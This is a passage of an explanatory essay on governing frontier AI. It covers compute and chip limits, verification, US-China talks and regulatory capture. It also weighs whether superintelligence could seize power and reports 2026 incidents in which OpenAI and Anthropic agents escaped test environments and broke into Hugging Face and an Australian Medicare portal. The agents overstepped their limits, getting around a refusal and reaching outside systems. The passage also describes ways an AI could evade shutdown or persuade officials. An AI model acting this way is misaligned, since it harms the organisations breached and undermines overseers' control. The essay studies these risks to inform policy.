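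| Sanders and Casar's bill | AI that matches or exceeds people | Don't build or deploy it, and pause advanced work until federal rules exist | A new federal agency | It applies in one country and faces a likely veto |
| OpenAI's limits | Capability thresholds, measured partly by perplexity | Demonstrate safeguards before going further | OpenAI names none | No first limit and no penalty |
| Amodei's principles | New frontier models and levels of capability | Assess, admit testers, wait 60 to 90 days, meet standards | A federal agency that can block models | Nobody has a reliable test of safety |
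| Anthropic's own rule | A new model that advances the frontier | Wait 14 days before using it for capability research | Anthropic | The company can change the rule |

### Enforcing a limit through chips

Chips are the easiest ingredient of AI to control. Researchers can copy an algorithm in seconds and work on it anywhere, but advanced chips are physical goods that depend on a few companies. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures most of these chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of those that AI developers use. A regulator could require these companies to record each chip's serial number and buyer, and would then know roughly who could train a very large model.

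Next, the law would require anyone planning a training run above some amount of compute to report it. The amount is easy to estimate from the number of chips, their speed and the time they run. A good chip of 2023 performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second, and developers achieve perhaps 40 percent of that in practice. With 100,000 such chips, a run of 10²⁷ operations would take

10²⁷ ÷ (10⁵ × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁷ seconds

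or about 290 days. An inspector who knew how many chips a company had could check whether its reports were plausible.

Owners might move the chips after buying them, so regulators would also need to check where they are. A server in a known place can send a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Since no signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, a quick answer shows that the chip is nearby. Suppose the server is in Singapore and the owner says the chip is in Malaysia. If the chip were in Beijing, 4,500 kilometres away, the answer would take at least 2 × 4,500 ÷ 300 = 30 milliseconds. A slow network could also delay the answer, but regulators would inspect an owner whose chips never answered quickly. The method fails if someone extracts the secret key and puts it in a device in Malaysia.

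Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, because the same chips can run a chatbot or train a forbidden model. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit suggested that chips could occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they were training. The company would give inspectors a history of the training run, and the inspectors would repeat small parts of it to see whether the fingerprints matched. They could catch a false history without repeating the whole run, which might cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

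Finally, someone needs the power to halt a run. The agency would order the company to stop and, if it refused, order the data centre's operator to disconnect the machines or the electricity company to cut the supply. These orders would come too late if the model had already copied itself elsewhere. Constantin reports that in September 2026 an AI agent escaped from the restricted environment where OpenAI was training it. The authorities may therefore have to halt a run well before the model seems dangerous.

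### How better algorithms erode a limit

A compute limit weakens as developers learn to train equally good models with less compute. In early 2025 Amodei told Schneider, in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei on AI Competition*, that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling roughly fourfold each year. Part of this may come from cheaper chips, but suppose the compute needed falls just as fast.

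Say that some dangerous ability now requires 10²⁷ operations, and that the law forbids any run above 10²⁶. The limit looks safe by a factor of ten. After *t* years, the ability requires only

10²⁷ ÷ 4ᵗ

operations. This reaches 10²⁶ when 4ᵗ = 10, which is after about 1.7 years. From then on, a company could develop the ability legally. If the requirement only halved each year, the limit would last about 3.3 years.

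The eight-chip limit in Yudkowsky and Soares's treaty would remain effective for longer. Eight chips perform about 10²³ operations in a year, so they could not produce the ability in that time until the number of operations required had fallen by a factor of 10,000. If it falls by a factor of four each year, this would take about 6.6 years, or longer if the treaty's ban on publishing efficiency research worked.

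Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) includes a complaint about Anthropic's lobbying. It criticizes sample legislation that defines frontier models as those trained with 10²⁵ operations, about 1 percent of what the largest models use today, on the grounds that such a threshold would burden small companies. But if the compute needed to match a given model keeps falling by a factor of four per year, a model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match today's best in a little over three years, so the threshold may soon be about right.

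A second condition can protect small companies. Anthropic's June 2026 framework covers developers only if they also have more than $500 million in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic also proposed reviewing the criteria every year and eventually replacing compute with measures of capability.

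In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) go further and propose regulating large AI developers as companies, whatever the size of any one model. They point out that governments already do this in finance and insurance, where risky products change quickly. A company can't escape such a rule by finding a better algorithm. The approach works less well if algorithms later improve so much that a small company can build a dangerous system.

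### Verification and the talks with China

Some of this machinery exists, but there is no working system of international inspection. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built software that could indicate which country its chips were in, but customers would choose whether to install it. The Chip Security Act, introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require location checks for the most powerful exported chips. Mowshowitz notes on his blog, thezvi, that Amodei supports it and two other bills on chips and China. Shavit's scheme for checking training runs was a design that would require new software on the chips.

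The United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have only begun to talk. After President Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a hotline for reporting AI incidents and a series of talks, which it calls the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and China's statement calls the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The next exchange was due by November, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Amodei applauds the hotline, which would help the two governments after an accident but doesn't restrict what either of them may build.

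Amodei hopes for more. In September, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026), he suggested an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement and compared it to the SALT agreements, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their nuclear missiles. He thinks this is barely possible. The SALT negotiators limited missile launchers largely because satellites could count them. Chips matter so much for verification for a similar reason, since a data centre with 100,000 of them is also hard to hide. A waiting period is much harder to verify, because a company that obeys it looks the same from outside as one that doesn't.

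Amodei also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips and the equipment for making them, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Wiblin thinks such controls would strengthen the American position in negotiations, but they could also make China less willing to negotiate. Hot Air reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman responded to Amodei's September essay by warning against "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". If the controls work, they also give China a reason to build its own chip industry. Inspectors could then no longer rely on a few companies outside China to tell them where the chips are.

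### Rivals and secret projects

Hot Air mainly objects that Amodei's law would bind only American companies. It cites a Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, that came within 0.6 points of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on one index in November, and a plan by 33 Chinese researchers for reaching full recursive self-improvement. If China carried on while the United States slowed down, it might build a superintelligence first.

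Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones too, because the Chinese companies learn from American models. They train on the models' outputs, a practice called distillation, and may steal algorithms or whole models. Suppose China is nine months behind and would progress at half its current speed without new American models to learn from. If the United States stopped, China would need 18 months to catch up.

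Such a pause would give the United States time for safety research and negotiation, but only until China caught up. The reply therefore supports a temporary slowdown by one country much better than a permanent ban. China may also have its own reasons to agree to limits. Hot Air itself mentions a warning in China's official AI safety framework about a self-accelerating trend towards recursive self-improvement, and no government has an obvious interest in building something that would overthrow it.

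Secret projects would become harder to prevent as algorithms improved. Today 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts of electricity, enough for more than 100,000 American homes, and an intelligence agency could probably find them. If the required compute fell by a factor of four each year, then after five years 1,000 chips could do in a month what 100,000 chips now do in 290 days. Those 1,000 chips would need only 1.4 megawatts and would fit easily into a warehouse.

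A secret project would still need talented people, and some of them might report it. If the treaty had stopped researchers elsewhere from publishing their discoveries, the project would also have to rely on its own. These obstacles would not last forever, but a delay of several years could be valuable. Amodei believes an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if researchers use the time to improve alignment.

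### Power and profit for those who make the rules

An agency that can stop any training run would be very powerful. Ball argues in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch* that licensing would concentrate too much power over such a fundamental technology. He also doubts that one agency could understand all of the risks or resist political pressure. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects governments to take control of frontier AI whether or not anyone thinks they should, and fears that power will end up with intelligence agencies or capricious officials.

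Recent experience supports them. In June 2026, not long after a row between Anthropic and the Pentagon, the Trump administration put export controls on the company's model Fable, then abruptly lifted them on 30 June. Mint's *America should not imprison frontier AI* accuses the government of making up rules as it went along, and warns that if regulators kept the best models from the public, the few people with access would gain great power.

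A law with clear criteria and a right of appeal would leave officials less room for favouritism than they had in June. Ball wants private organisations to do much of the verification of safety claims, and Amodei would let either government staff or licensed private groups serve as evaluators. Leicht looks for security measures that spread some of the power instead of concentrating all of it.

Bans and licensing create different dangers. A licensing agency decides who may own a system more powerful than everyone else's, and it might favor its friends. Under a ban, nobody may own one, so officials have fewer favors to grant. But a ban as strict as the one Yudkowsky and Soares propose needs inspectors almost everywhere, with the right to search any building that might contain nine advanced chips.

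The companies might also benefit from the rules they propose. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) points out that large firms can afford compliance more easily than new competitors can. Hot Air adds that many of the outside evaluators are too close to Anthropic. A law could reduce this conflict of interest by using government staff as evaluators or barring evaluators from taking the companies' money.

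UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) quotes David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, accusing Anthropic of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves. It also includes the economist Alex Tabarrok's reply that real capture happens slowly and mostly in private, whereas the debate about AI is public and most people distrust the industry.

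Anthropic's lobbying is better evidence than any general theory. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, likes Amodei's essay, but he told readers to judge the company by its actions. According to Common Dreams, he noted that the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists had promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Amodei now says he wants the government to have stronger powers, and one of Anthropic's lobbyists has promised to revise the draft.

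This episode suggests that Anthropic wanted weak rules for itself, not strict ones to crush its rivals. Both could be true if the rules burdened newcomers and barely touched the largest companies. The suspicion makes much less sense for a ban on superintelligence, because the leading companies would lose the most.

### The benefits people would give up

Prevention also means losing whatever good the unbuilt systems would have done, including preventing the deaths that Bostrom counts. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, replies that slowing down would not take away the AI people already have. Companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow, and everyone could go on using existing models, which she thinks could still transform science and medicine. People would therefore lose much less from a delay, but they would still lose something, because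 curing some diseases may require more capable systems than those we have.

The Blaze argues that past warnings were wrong. In 2019, when Amodei was research director at OpenAI, the company withheld the full version of its model GPT-2 because it feared fake news and spam, and today the model looks primitive. This is a fair reason to ask for evidence with each new warning. But OpenAI released the full model within the year, so its mistake did very little harm, while ignoring a warning that turned out to be right might be impossible to correct.

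Mint argues that societies adapt best when AI improves gradually, and that if regulators held back several generations of models and then released them all together, the sudden jump could cause chaos. A law that stops companies from training more powerful models avoids this problem, because there are none to hold back. If the law blocked only the release, companies that kept training would build up the hidden stock of powerful systems that Mint fears, and could use it to develop the next generation.

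## Whether greater intelligence would bring power over people

Most supporters of a ban or a handover expect that a superintelligence could take charge if it tried. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists at Princeton, disagree in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool, and that people can stay in control of it without drastic laws or technical breakthroughs. They think a normal technology can still be important, and count electricity and the internet as examples.

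### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor, quoted in Wladawsky-Berger (2025), think the word "intelligence" conflates capability, which is skill at tasks, with power, which is the ability to change the world. The best chess program plays far better than any human, but anyone can unplug it. People today have much the same brains as people 10,000 years ago but vastly more power, because of their tools, knowledge and organisations. AI could add to that power without taking it away from people.

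They also doubt that more intelligence would help equally with everything. Narayanan, in slides also called *AI as Normal Technology*, lists three kinds of limit on what people can do. In chess, people are limited by how much they can calculate, and computers can calculate more, but Narayanan thinks most tasks aren't like chess. Writing itself has limits, and a novel a thousand times better than *Middlemarch* may not be possible. In medical research the obstacle is missing knowledge, which often comes only from trials that take years.

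Governing a country looks more like medical research than chess, because nobody knows what a pension reform will do until people have lived with it. But a system trying to seize power wouldn't have to govern well. Hacking is a lot like chess, since the rules are fixed and the attacker finds out at once whether a move has worked.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *the mistake of conflating intelligence*, makes the related argument that Donald Trump is powerful because hundreds of millions of people consider his government legitimate and it gives him authority, not because he has the best brain on Earth. By this reasoning, being able to outwit every general would not give an AI command of any soldiers.

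On the other side, Patel cites the economist Garett Jones, who found that a person's IQ correlates only modestly with their income, while a country's average IQ correlates strongly with how well the country does. The second correlation is hard to interpret, because rich countries also have better schools and healthier children. But if groups do gain more from intelligence than individuals do, we should compare a superintelligence with a country rather than a clever person. Millions of AI copies that trusted each other could form their own organisation without winning over any humans.

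### Whether slow change makes ordinary rules enough

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform society over decades, because new methods have to become useful products and then people have to adopt them. In an example from the legal review site Jotwell, one company builds a new language model and another uses it to make a better legal research tool, but somebody still has to convince law firms to buy it. Factories took decades to benefit from electric motors because their owners had to reorganise the work. Narayanan also notes in his slides that Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI, said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. Forecasters now expect the profession to grow for decades.

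If change is slow and companies stay in control of their systems, the rules that already bind companies can provide most of the regulation needed. Narayanan and Kapoor would add measures that help society absorb shocks, such as protecting a free press. They warn that many defences against superintelligence would concentrate power in governments and large companies, and that drastic measures would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. They also reject the idea behind capability limits like OpenAI's. *At a glance*, their list of essays, summarises one as claiming that no capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts.

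But slow adoption protects people only from AI that spreads because customers choose it. It wouldn't slow a system that broke into other people's computers. The 2025 essay describes AI far more advanced than today's, but Narayanan and Kapoor say they don't know what comes after that, which is the stage that matters most to the futility argument. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, expects much more progress and therefore thinks nobody can treat AI as a normal technology.

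In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, published in September 2026 after that summer's attacks by AI agents, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) admitted several mistakes. They had paid too little attention to dangers that arise while companies are still developing and testing a model. They had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They had also underestimated how quickly AI, which improves unevenly, could get good at one thing, such as hacking.

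Kapoor and Narayanan think their main prediction held up. The agents showed what they could do while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding their traces, and the public reacted fiercely. Kapoor and Narayanan now want the law to make companies liable for what their agents do. They also want more investment in control, which means restricting what an agent can reach and do, regardless of its goals. They say existing methods would have prevented the best-known of the attacks, but that controlling more capable agents remains an unsolved problem.

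Liability is an ordinary form of regulation, and it would probably make companies much more careful. It works less well for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it has. The sceptics' case therefore depends on control keeping pace with capability, and they say they are only cautiously optimistic that it will.

*p(Doom) Is Stupid*, written by two veterans of environmental debates for Breakthrough Journal, is also sceptical. It finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, though it accepts that software can do terrible damage without any. This is right, but it weakens the reassurance, because an AI that takes over a power grid controls it even if it was only completing a task somebody gave it.

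Paul Christiano draws the opposite lesson from the same events. He helped invent the standard method of training chatbots on human feedback, later led safety work at the US government's AI agency, and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 50% if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He expects AI systems to have advantages in hacking, politics, persuasion, robotics and weapons. People have long used each of these to gain power, so his view directly challenges the distinction between capability and power.

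### Who benefits from talk of superintelligence

In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, James O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, focuses more on who gains when people worry about superintelligence than on whether one could rule. He argues that the loudest warnings come from the people building the technology, and that these warnings make the executives look indispensable, justify enormous investment, and draw attention away from the power their companies already have.

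O'Sullivan gives the example of Amazon's warehouses, where handheld devices set workers' routes and track their pace. Yet the 2023 US executive order on AI, which President Trump has since revoked, put its strictest duties on developers of very large models. O'Sullivan also notes that since the mid-twentieth century, researchers have been promising that human-level AI is a couple of decades away. He finds that timeframe convenient because it attracts money while postponing accountability.

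His best example is the attempt by OpenAI's board to dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023. The board had the legal right to do it, but employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them all, and within days Altman was back and most of the board was gone. Money and loyalty decided the outcome, which supports the sceptics' view that intelligence is not the main source of power. But if a board can't dismiss a chief executive whom its staff and main investor depend on, it may also struggle to switch off an AI system that those same people depend on.

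O'Sullivan is right that a prediction can serve the people who make it, but this doesn't make the prediction false. Not everyone who worries about AI has something to sell. Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely, puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, according to Common Dreams. People can also have motives for dismissing such predictions. The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true.

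O'Sullivan doesn't claim that existing rules are enough. He suggests giving workers a say over the software that manages them and citizens' assemblies a say over facial recognition. He also suggests requiring developers to demonstrate safety before deployment and limiting the most dangerous research by international agreement. The last two rules would be useful against a superintelligence, whether or not he expects one.

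### An AI with a control problem of its own

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), the economist Joshua Gans accepts that a superintelligence might be able to take everything and asks whether it would choose to. He starts from Bostrom's story about an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which turns the whole world into paperclip factories.

In his model, every person has a strength *s* between 0 and 1 and holds resources *f*(*s*). Anyone can take everything from anyone weaker. The AI starts with a strength of 0 and can raise it to *y* at a cost of *c*(*y*). It then has

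∫₀^*y* *f*(*s*) d*s* − *c*(*y*)

left for making paperclips. It keeps getting stronger as long as the next increase brings in more than it costs.

Suppose that people hold 100 units in equal shares and that reaching strength *y* costs the AI 40*y*² units. Each increase in strength then gains the AI more than it costs, up to *y* = 1, so the AI takes everything and has 100 − 40 = 60 units left. If the cost is 100*y*² instead, the AI does best to stop at *y* = 0.5, where it has 50 − 25 = 25 units left and the stronger half of humanity keeps its property. Even in this simple version, better defences can protect people by raising the cost of gaining power.

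Gans also assumes that an AI can improve itself only by building and switching on other AIs with specialised goals, and that gaining power requires an AI that specialises in gaining power. The paperclip AI would therefore have to build a stronger AI whose goal was power instead of paperclips. The new AI would take all the resources and leave none for paperclips. The first AI never switches it on, because a few paperclips are better than none. It can safely create research AIs, since they have no power to take anything from it. It gets its resources by trading with people, who are no worse off.

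Gans discusses two ways the argument could fail. First, a superintelligence might be better than people at controlling what it creates. He doubts this, because a powerful AI that was unsure whether its job was finished would have a reason to keep itself running and keep gathering power. The second, more serious problem is that an AI might be able to improve itself while keeping its goals. It then wouldn't need an independent successor, and the danger would return. Gans leaves this question to AI researchers and says his paper is not a call for complacency.

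Copying is another problem, because an exact copy of the paperclip AI would also want paperclips, and the two would have no conflict of interest. An AI could gain a lot of power by running a million copies of itself, as in Karnofsky's scenario, without building anything that threatened it.

It might also decide to take the risk. Suppose it can earn 5 units by trading, while a successor would seize 60 units for it with probability *q* and otherwise leave it with nothing. Creating the successor is worthwhile if 60*q* > 5, which means *q* is above about 8 percent. The model in effect sets *q* at zero.

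People have the same control problem, and competition has kept them building more capable AI anyway. Several competing AIs could be in the same race, which Gans's model doesn't cover because it contains only one AI. His argument is still useful against the claim that an AI would obviously want to create a stronger one. But it gives regulators little to rely on, and it doesn't apply if a person builds an AI to gain power, such as one for an army.

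### What the persuasion experiments found

An AI that could talk people into anything would not need to seize power from them. In the largest study of political persuasion by AI, published in *Science* in 2025, Kobi Hackenburg of the University of Oxford and his colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. An average version of the AI moved opinions by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, and the most persuasive version by about 16. More than a third of the effect remained after a month. Training a model to persuade made it up to 51 percent more persuasive, and well-chosen instructions made it up to 27 percent more persuasive. These methods mattered more than using a bigger model or tailoring the arguments to the listener, but they tended to make the models less accurate.

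That study didn't show whether AI was more persuasive than skilled human persuaders. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint that they later extended. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners. In three of the experiments, listeners rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, chatted by text with an AI or a human without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about something nonpolitical.

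The AI models moved opinions by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how the humans compared. The best persuaders in every group except the first could win up to £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in opinion, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a tournament with 1,154 entrants | 87 | About 13 tournament conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
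| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice, after about 10,000 conversations each in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research on issues they had chosen | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who came back for coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours with a tool that showed what the AI would have said | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, where the AI did slightly better than its average. In the first two experiments, which included everyone in the table except the canvassers, none of the 275 human persuaders had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. Among listeners who initially opposed the policy, 48 percent of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24 to 34 percent of those who talked to humans, depending on the group of persuaders.

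The AI seems to have won through speed and volume. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues made the AI write messages of human length at human speed, its checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across all the groups, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well. Whether the claims were true didn't matter much, and listeners could hardly tell which ones were.

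This partly supports the sceptics, because it doesn't suggest that the AI had superhuman insight into people. There is also a limit to how much text people can read in a conversation. At 294 words per reply, a typical conversation contained about 1,900 words from the AI, which take around eight minutes to read. The conversations usually lasted about 14 minutes, so an AI could not send several times as much and expect anyone to read it. But a future AI might find better arguments instead of more of them.

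The fourth experiment measured behaviour by giving 2,888 people a £1 bonus and letting them donate any part of it to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by about 21 pence compared with the control, while talking to one of 18 professional canvassers raised it by about 7 pence. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years.

In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the researchers contacted the listeners again. Among the 2,782 who rated the policies a second time, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

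### From changing a mind to giving orders

A shift of thirteen points is enough to move someone from mild opposition to mild support. Obedience requires much more, because a soldier or a tax inspector has to keep carrying out orders for years, including orders they dislike and some that do them serious harm.

The most that anyone could lose in these experiments was £1, and many people give to charity without any persuasion. In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at persuading anyone to act against their own interests. The experiments don't refute this, because participants had so little at stake. Listeners also heard only one side, whereas outside the experiments a politician or a newspaper would usually reply, perhaps with the help of another AI.

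Hackenburg and colleagues mention further limits. Their participants had signed up for paid surveys and gave the conversation their full attention. Most people give a political message a few seconds, and an AI has to reach them before it can persuade them. The researchers also tested only text, and an AI may be more or less persuasive in speech or face to face.

However, an AI that ruled by persuasion might need to win over only a few officials and could ignore most of the public. Suppose it has a 20 percent chance of persuading each of five officials to give it access to a government network. If all five have to agree, its chance of success is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03 percent. If any one of them can grant access alone, it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67 percent. The first figure would be higher if an argument that worked on one official also worked on the others. An adviser who talks to a minister every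 day could also have much more influence than a stranger in a 14-minute chat. Hackenburg and colleagues say the effect of repeated conversations still needs research.

The experiments support O'Sullivan's concern at least as well as they support fears of AI rule. The models produced arguments for whatever position the researchers gave them. A rich campaign could use such a system too, and the companies that own the best models could decide which causes those models can be used to promote. Rules against manipulation could apply to both campaigns and companies, since both have people who can be held responsible and money to pay fines.

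### What an AI would still need

An AI that escaped from its developer and set out to govern a country would need electricity, chips, physical labour, human cooperation and time.

At present, people can cut off an AI's electricity, most of which comes from a grid that AI companies don't run. This dependence is weakening slightly as AI companies build their own power supplies. Musk's AI company, which O'Sullivan criticises for air pollution, runs gas turbines at its Memphis site, so an order to the grid operator would not shut the site down. But the turbines still need fuel and mechanics. Spreading across several countries would protect an AI better than owning turbines, because several governments would then have to act together to shut it down. This is one reason to take seriously Christiano's view that shutting down a hostile AI is harder than it sounds.

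A superintelligent AI would depend even more on chips, which wear out. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 chips, the work was unexpectedly interrupted 419 times in 54 days, mostly by hardware failures. Without spare parts, an AI might run for years, but on fewer and fewer machines. Making new chips requires thousands of suppliers and some of the most complicated factories in the world, and no AI is close to running these without people. Better algorithms reduce the dependence on chips faster than new factories could. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by three-quarters each year, an AI that lost half its chips could make up the loss in six months.

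To run a country, an AI would also need someone or something to do the physical work. The world has around 3.5 billion workers but just over 4 million industrial robots, most of which are arms that repeat a few movements in a factory. Drones are much more advanced, as the war in Ukraine has shown. An AI could therefore do a lot of damage with machines before it could run a country with them, since blowing up a power station is far easier than operating one. It could also hire people over the internet, who might never learn who was paying them, but it would need money to do so.

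The dependence Patel describes is on human cooperation, and delegation may be weakening it faster than persuasion is. An AI doesn't need citizens to regard it as legitimate if it drafts the orders that a legitimate president signs. Soldiers would obey the orders because they came from the president. The AI would lose this authority as soon as the president stopped signing, unless the orders went to autonomous weapons that did not check who had written them.

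Perhaps the widest disagreement is over how much time an AI would need to gain power. Narayanan and Kapoor expect it to take decades, while Christiano thinks a swarm of AI agents could try to overthrow a government as early as 2027, and might succeed. They may partly be talking about different things. Building an economy that runs without people would take many years, however fast the AI could think, because concrete still has to set and factories have to be built in the right order. Disabling a government might take days. An AI that did so might still need millions of people to keep the electricity running, which would give them bargaining power.

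People can use these dependencies against an AI only if they can manage without it. If a country's hospitals, banks and benefit payments all ran on the same data centres as the AI, cutting the power would hurt citizens within hours, and ministers might not dare to do it. The AI would still need electricity, but the threat to cut it off would no longer be believable. A country can therefore lose its hold over AI even if robots and chips don't improve.

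### Observations that would favour either side

The sceptics gain little support from the fact that AI has not taken over yet, because hardly anyone thinks past systems were capable of it. It would be much better evidence if AI outperformed experts at most intellectual work and still gained little power over people. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that trained people with simple software would continue to match AI at forecasting events such as elections. If that is still true in several years, they are probably right about limits on other kinds of social skill too. It would also help their case if a tenth conversation with a persuasive AI changed people's minds no more than the first, or if no agent escaped from companies that properly used the known methods of control.

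The case that greater intelligence would bring power over people would be much stronger if AI could get people to make large sacrifices. A company could test this by letting an AI try to persuade employees to break a security rule they knew well, while colleagues warned them not to. A factory that built robots for months without any people inside would show that the need for human labour was disappearing. An AI agent that earned enough to rent its own computers and kept running for weeks while its developer tried to stop it would show that it no longer needed human permission.

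Some of the most useful evidence might come from ordinary offices. Managers could switch off an AI system for a week and see whether their staff could still do the work. They could also look for decisions that everyone thought were wrong but carried out anyway because nobody knew how to make them without the AI. If such decisions became common, AI would have gained power over people without becoming more intelligent than it is now.

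## Whether authorities can see and act in time

Ordinary regulation can control AI only if somebody notices a system misbehaving and can act before the damage spreads. In 2026, AI agents from two leading companies broke into other organisations' computers. The agents were far from superintelligent, yet one government learned of a break-in nearly three months late.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

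In July, OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack, and it had switched off their usual safeguards because it expected them to stay inside an isolated test environment. According to *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, a Reuters report by Satter, Seetharaman and Cai, an agent first tried to get out around 9 July. The intrusion at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, lasted from Saturday 11 July to 13 July.

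Hugging Face noticed the attack, stopped it and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was behind it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) made the attack public on 16 July. According to Reuters' sources, OpenAI realised only after the disclosure that its own agent was responsible. Its staff found traces in their logs on the weekend of 18 July, the two companies first spoke around 20 July, and OpenAI went public a day later. OpenAI said the Reuters report contained several inaccuracies but didn't say what they were.

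OpenAI could have acted much sooner. According to its own report on the incident, summarised by Metz and Stone in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*, an internal team saw models reaching the open internet in late May, about six weeks before the attack. The company conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response".

It is harder to say when the US government acted. OpenAI said it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. The FBI declined to comment, and Reuters could not establish whether the bureau had opened an investigation. About two months had passed before Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry in early September, as Axios reported. His inquiry seems to be the first official step with a public date.

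### The Medicare portal

The Australian case went much more slowly. In June an OpenAI agent was researching public spending on medicines. After a health agency's site refused it some data, the agent got into an old statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and copied unpublished statistics and internal files. The statistics were totals that identified nobody, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), and OpenAI found no sign that the agent had reached patients' records.

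Prime Minister Anthony Albanese dated the Medicare portal access to 18 June, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). OpenAI notified the government on 10 September, 84 days later. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses official emails and messages to place the access between 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in eastern Australia, which makes the gap 83 days by local date.

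Nobody noticed at the time, and apparently nobody stopped the agent. OpenAI found the incident in August, when it reviewed billions of training and test runs. Four weeks later, it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for the portal. The email went at 2.42 a.m. to an address for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day, and they first saw it almost 36 hours later. Staff confirmed the weakness in the portal on 15 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute didn't hear about the incident until nine days after the email arrived.

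The agency had already begun repairs on 14 September. The first formal step by the government as a whole was a rapid review of whether existing laws, penalties and reporting arrangements were good enough. The prime minister's department (PM&C) released the review's *Terms of Reference* on 24 September.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (local dates) |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in | 11 to 13 July | 19 June |
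| Who noticed first | Hugging Face, around 13 July | OpenAI, by 12 August |
| Who stopped it | Hugging Face | Apparently nobody |
| When OpenAI knew | Between 16 and 20 July | By 12 August |
| Who told the authorities | Hugging Face, by 16 July | OpenAI, on 10 September |
| First official act with a public date | Senate inquiry, early September | Terms of a government review, 24 September |

There were other such cases. Infobae reports at least four unauthorised accesses to Australian government sites. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had got out of their test environments and into three outside organisations, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The earliest of the tests involved took place in April, according to Anadolu Agency.

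### What the law allows

The European Commission has the strongest powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and order a company to restrict the model or withdraw it from the European market. Developers of the most capable models must also report serious incidents. Under a voluntary code that OpenAI has signed, they should report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

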